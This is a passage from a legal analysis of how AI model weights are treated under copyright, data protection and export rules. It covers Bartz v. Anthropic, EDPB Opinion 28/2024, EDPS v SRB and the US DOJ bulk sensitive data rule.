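In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by a group of authors, an American judge treated copies of books differently depending on how Anthropic had got them. The company had bought printed books, scanned them and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded millions of pirated books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. He ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not passed any on. But he held that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even though Anthropic had used some of them for training. Two files with the same words could therefore have a different legal status depending on where they came from, which Skala calls their Colour.

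Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). It also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies of them, "except scanned copies" (*$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*). So it could presumably keep a scan of a purchased book while deleting a pirated file of the same book. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

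Anthropic did not have to destroy Claude. This fits Alsup's ruling that Anthropic was wrong to acquire and keep the pirated files, but not to train on books. The plaintiffs had not shown that Claude could reproduce substantial parts of their books, so the court did not decide whether a model that had memorised a book would be a copy of it.

A regulator can order a company to delete a model because the company obtained the training data wrongfully. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, because it had misled users about facial recognition. The order did not depend on whether the models could reproduce anybody's photo. Deleting the models removes the developer's profit from the wrong, which deleting only the original photos would not do. But destroying a whole model would be a very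 severe penalty if only a tiny part of its training data was obtained wrongfully.

### When a model is anonymous

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If a model's weights contain such information, a company needs a legal basis to store, copy or run the model. Otherwise, the GDPR does not restrict the weights, although it still covers the training data and any personal information that users type in.

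Regulators have disagreed about whether model weights contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data because its weights represent relationships between fragments of words, not facts about particular people. Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, for an opinion. That December, the EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that some models trained on personal data are anonymous and others are not, so authorities have to judge each model separately.

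SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* says that a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into it, or extract personal data from it with queries. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that the assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and that it should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model.

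This test is demanding because the risk has to be insignificant for every person in the data. Suppose a developer trains a model on the medical records of a million patients, and a user can get it to output the records of 20 of them. The model is not anonymous, even if the records of the other 99.998 percent can't be extracted. A low average extraction rate is no defence here, just as it would not help Meta against a claim over *Harry Potter*.

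An authority that finds personal data in a model can order the developer to fix the problem or, in a serious case, erase the model. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict its later use, even if the training was illegal. The authority can still fine the developer for the training. The Federal Trade Commission took the opposite approach with Everalbum, requiring the company to delete models because of how they were trained.

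*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that existing law still does not directly specify how to classify memorised information, and asks whether it should matter that the information is latent in the weights until a query brings it out. The EDPB's test gives latent information some significance, because a model can fail the test before it has disclosed anything.

### Personal data for one holder but not another

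In September 2025, after the EDPB issued its opinion, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, a consultancy. The SRB could match each code to a name, but Deloitte could not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told these people that Deloitte would receive their data.

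The comments were clearly personal data for the SRB. The court held that they might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who had written them, such as combining them with other information. But the SRB's duty to name the recipients arose when it collected the comments and depended on its own position, so it had to tell people about Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.

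The ruling's reasoning may apply to weights, although the case did not concern AI. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, trains a model on their records and keeps the list that matches codes to names. If the model outputs the record of patient 4821, the hospital can look up the patient's name. A software company in another country that holds an identical copy of the weights may have no way to identify the patient. The model could then be personal data for the hospital but not for the company.

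The court's reasoning works only if the record itself does not identify the patient. A neighbour might recognise a patient from an unusual diagnosis, a date and a small town. If the hospital published the weights, some of the people who downloaded them would know some of the patients, so the reasoning helps a company with a few controlled copies much more than a developer of open-weight models. A leak could also turn anonymous weights into personal data if they reached someone who could identify the patients.

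In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, and would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to. The second rule could matter a lot for weights, since a developer that could not identify anyone in its model might not have to consider whether people who downloaded it could.

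The proposal also covers especially sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a model by accident. A developer that found such data would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, as retraining a large model might, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The provider of a hosted model could try to do this with a filter, but a developer that had already published the weights could not.

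### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule on sensitive data applies whether or not anyone can identify the people concerned. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) sets out the rule (28 CFR Part 202). Since April 2025, it has limited access to large sets of Americans' data by six "countries of concern" and by people and companies linked to them. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

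The rule applies to data above certain amounts, such as the health records of more than 10,000 Americans or the genomes of more than 100. It covers this data even if it is anonymised or encrypted, because a foreign government may be able to combine it with other data or break the encryption. The rule prohibits data brokerage, which includes selling data and licensing access to it. It generally allows employment, vendor and investment agreements that give access to the data if the American company meets security requirements.

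L&E Global's *The DOJ Bulk Data Transfer Rule* quotes the beginning of one of the rule's examples, in which the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The chatbot is not meant to disclose the data but can do so when queried. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company.

The Justice Department concludes that the subsidiary's licensing of the chatbot is prohibited data brokerage. Licensing a chatbot does not necessarily give access to its training data, but the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could use this one to get the data. Hosted access can therefore count as access to data under the department's rule, even when no weights are transferred. BIS's cloud opinions do not treat the same subscription as an export of the software, because BIS considers whether the program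 is exported, not what data customers can get out of it.

In another example, an online gambling company has an algorithm trained on bulk identifiers of its users. The US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm and shares it with its parent so that the parent can extract the identifiers from it. The department treats this as illegal evasion of the ban on buying the data.

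Both examples depend on what a customer can recover from the model. A model that can disclose none of its training data is not restricted just because that data was bulk data. Neither example specifies how much a model must be able to disclose. Suppose a company trains a model on the health records of 100,000 Americans, tries to extract the records of 1,000 of them chosen at random, and succeeds for 150. It should expect that the records of about 15,000 people are extractable, which is above the limit of 10,000. If it succeeded for only five, the estimate would be 500. The company could then argue that the model gives no access to bulk data, but a customer with better methods might recover more.

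The rule covers leaked data more clearly than the Export Administration Regulations do. It excludes data that is "lawfully available to the public", for example from government records or open databases. Medical records that a hacker has posted online are available to the public but not lawfully, so a model that recites them could still be restricted. A developer that publishes weights for free may have more freedom, since data brokerage covers sales, licences and similar commercial transactions. As under 4E091 and China's draft, giving a model to everyone may be easier than selling it to one Chinese customer.

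### Contents, history and means

These rules use three kinds of evidence: what somebody can recover from a model, how a company got the data or made the model, and what a particular holder can do. Several rules combine two of these.

| Rule or argument | What decides the answer | Can it differ between identical files? |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA* | Whether the model can reproduce the work | No |
| Smith's test in *Getty* | Whether the model has ever contained a copy of the work | No |
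| Getty's argument on appeal | Whether making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright | No |
| *Bartz* | How the company got each book | Yes |
| EDPB opinion | What anyone with likely access to the model could recover | Yes, if one copy is public and the other is well protected |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Whether this holder can identify the people | Yes |
| US bulk-data rule | Whether the model can disclose bulk data, and to whom | Yes, depending on the customer |

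A rule about origin can allow one file of a novel and restrict an identical one, because the first came from a bookshop and the second from a pirate library. But all copies of a model's weights share one training history, so a rule about how the developer trained the model covers every copy, whoever holds it, and works much like a rule about content.

The kinds of evidence also differ in who can get them. A publisher can show that a model has memorised a novel if it has the novel and enough access to test the model, but it needs the developer's records to show that the developer trained on a pirated copy. If a rule depends on a holder's means, a regulator must find out what else the holder has, such as the hospital's list of names, and check again whenever the model changes hands.
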